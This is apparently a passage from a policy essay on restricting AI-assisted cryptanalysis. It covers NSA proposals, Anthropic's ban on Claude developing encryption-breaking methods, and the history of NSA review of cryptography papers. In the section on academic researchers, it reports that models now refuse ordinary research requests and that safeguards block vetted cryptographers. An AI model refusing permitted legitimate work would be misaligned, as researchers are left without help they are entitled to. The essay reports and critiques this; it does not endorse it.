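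Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the government's role. He described encryption as a special case and said governments should make decisions like who sees what, and when. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested that only government institutions and national laboratories might be allowed some dangerous capabilities, including the ability to break encryption.

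Daniel Castro argues against the NSA's plans in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed. His best example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, for which government agencies would have held keys to unlock people's messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, and the government eventually dropped the chip. A rule against outsiders studying such a system would have kept the flaw hidden.

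Castro also recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard to weaken it, as emerged after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. That history makes the proposal to show findings to the NSA first the most troubling of the three measures. The agency gathers foreign secrets as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep a useful weakness to itself. In its favour, the agency publicly urged everyone in December to abandon the weakened methods. A rule giving it first sight of findings would be easier to defend if it also required the agency to warn the affected software makers by a fixed date.

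### The cost to academic researchers

On 8 December Anthropic changed its rules to ban all customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*). New safeguards also block such requests. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI's abilities in mathematics and cryptography were improving fast and that safeguards had to keep pace, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026).

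Programmers can still add encryption to an app or fix faulty code. Anthropic expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But it concedes that the safeguards may block legitimate work, including number theory, the design of new cryptography and the study of how much computation different problems require.

A tiny share of all sessions can be a large share of one field's work, because nearly everyone who uses Claude is doing something else. Suppose people hold 10 million sessions on Opus in some period. Then 0.006% is 600 sessions. If all of those come from cryptography researchers, the effect on them depends on how many sessions they hold in total:

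| Sessions by cryptography researchers | Share of all sessions | Share of their sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 6% |

Anthropic's figure is consistent with either row, so it is weak evidence of how much the field is harmed. It also covers only Opus, and people working on very hard mathematics may prefer Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. If cryptographers stopped using Claude, the share of affected sessions would fall even though the loss to research had grown. A more informative figure would be the share of researchers' legitimate requests that the safeguards block, counted separately for cryptography and number theory.

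The safeguards apply even to security researchers whom Anthropic has vetted and admitted to its programme, so a professor who has spent twenty years testing encryption gets the same refusal as an anonymous stranger. Only the companies' own staff and the officials they work with have fuller access.

The restrictions also cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements. Everybody is now hurrying to adopt these methods, so a hidden flaw in one of them would do serious damage. An outside academic who tried to use Claude to repeat Anthropic's July work on HAWK would probably be blocked. Green's point about timing counts against this part of the policy, because a flaw is much easier to fix before the world depends on the method.

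Grubbs most fears the long-term effect of restrictions. He calls the safety concerns legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would let the NSA achieve "the strangulation of independent, and especially academic, research". Colleagues have told him that the models now refuse ordinary research requests they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He expects big companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and universities cannot get. He also expects that some academics would join the AI laboratories and work in secret, and that others would leave for Europe.

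Some of these claims are more likely than others. Grubbs doesn't say how many colleagues were refused, and the rules were only hours old when he wrote. Moving to Europe would help an academic escape an American clearance rule but not Anthropic's safeguards, which apply to all its customers. The prediction about exceptions is more convincing, since large American companies did well when Anthropic chose its first partners for Mythos. His worry about defenders is also convincing, because engineers have to understand a weakness and compare possible replacements, and the safeguards could block help with both.

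Academics can still use pen and paper, as Grubbs admits, or an open-weight model. So can a hostile government, which can also pay for far more computing power. The restriction therefore holds back researchers who follow the rules and people with bad intentions but few resources, but it does much less to hold back the opponents the NSA fears most.

### When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers

The NSA has tried to limit academic cryptography before. In July 1977 one of its employees wrote to IEEE, the engineering society, warning that authors who presented cryptography papers at an international conference might break arms export laws. He wrote as a private member, and the agency denied involvement. That October the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented two papers on behalf of his students, because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend.

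The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, making it a crime for him to discuss his invention. It withdrew the order after his university protested. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, warned publicly that open publication could damage national security.

The two sides then reached a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group, and in 1981 the group recommended voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the practice never became law and faded during the 1980s.

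The arrangement proved weak in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. Xerox agreed, but somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Open cryptography flourished in those years and led to much of the protection for online shopping and banking. That is a strong reason to distrust the agency's judgement of what the public can safely know. But the comparison with December 2026 is imperfect, because many of the early papers helped people make codes, while the new findings would help people break codes already in use.

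Control would also work differently now. In 1981 a mathematician could ignore the NSA, do the work on paper and publish it in any willing journal. A researcher who depends on a hosted AI model needs the company's continued permission, which the company can withdraw for a whole subject at once. Restricting the tool may therefore succeed where a request to authors failed, at least for people who can't run an equally good model themselves.

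### Whether defenders can act before others rediscover the findings

The joint statement gives reason to expect that others will rediscover the weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic did not make clear whether they had found the same ones. If they had, two teams working separately reached the same result within months, and a third probably could too. If they found different ones, there may be more left to find. Neither possibility suggests that the secret will last many years.

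One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and the best open-weight models have a similar lag. Rivals may need longer than that to repeat the findings, because the laboratories were testing unreleased models. They would also have to choose the right problem. Even if they found a weakness, they might not be able to use it to read people's messages. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, which few others have.

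On the other hand, rivals have already learned from the warnings that AI can find weaknesses in common encryption, and press reports have pointed them towards elliptic curves. This is an idea hazard, but the government could hardly have avoided it, since organisations are unlikely to replace expensive systems unless they are told why.

Defenders can move at very different speeds. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Google and Mozilla are also speeding up, which should protect many people through their browsers, but a hospital with old equipment may need years.

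Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 of 100 organisations have already switched, 25 will have done so in six months and 70 in three years. Publishing an attack today would expose 95 of them. If it stayed secret for six months, 75 would be exposed when it came out, and if it stayed secret for three years, 30 would be. Even a short delay therefore protects some organisations, as Sullivan argues.

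The calculation assumes that organisations switch equally fast whether or not they know the details. Schneier's argument is strongest if knowing the details makes them switch faster. Suppose 95 organisations have yet to switch, and that within six months vague warnings would persuade only 10 of them, while publication would persuade 45. If others then rediscovered the weakness, secrecy would leave 85 exposed and publication 50, though publication would also have exposed all 95 at the start. How fast organisations switch in early 2027 will be good evidence on this point.

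Switching to new encryption cannot protect messages that spies have already copied. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read later. If a diplomatic message from 2024 has to stay secret for ten years, an attack available in 2027 exposes it for seven of those years, and one available in 2031 exposes it for three. Keeping the attack method secret is therefore useful for these messages even if every computer switches tomorrow.

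That argument supports withholding the method for a while but doesn't require withholding everything. The companies could name the affected algorithms once the main software makers are ready, and let independent cryptographers examine the evidence in confidence. They could also set a date for deciding whether to publish the rest, which they didn't do in their statement of 5 December.
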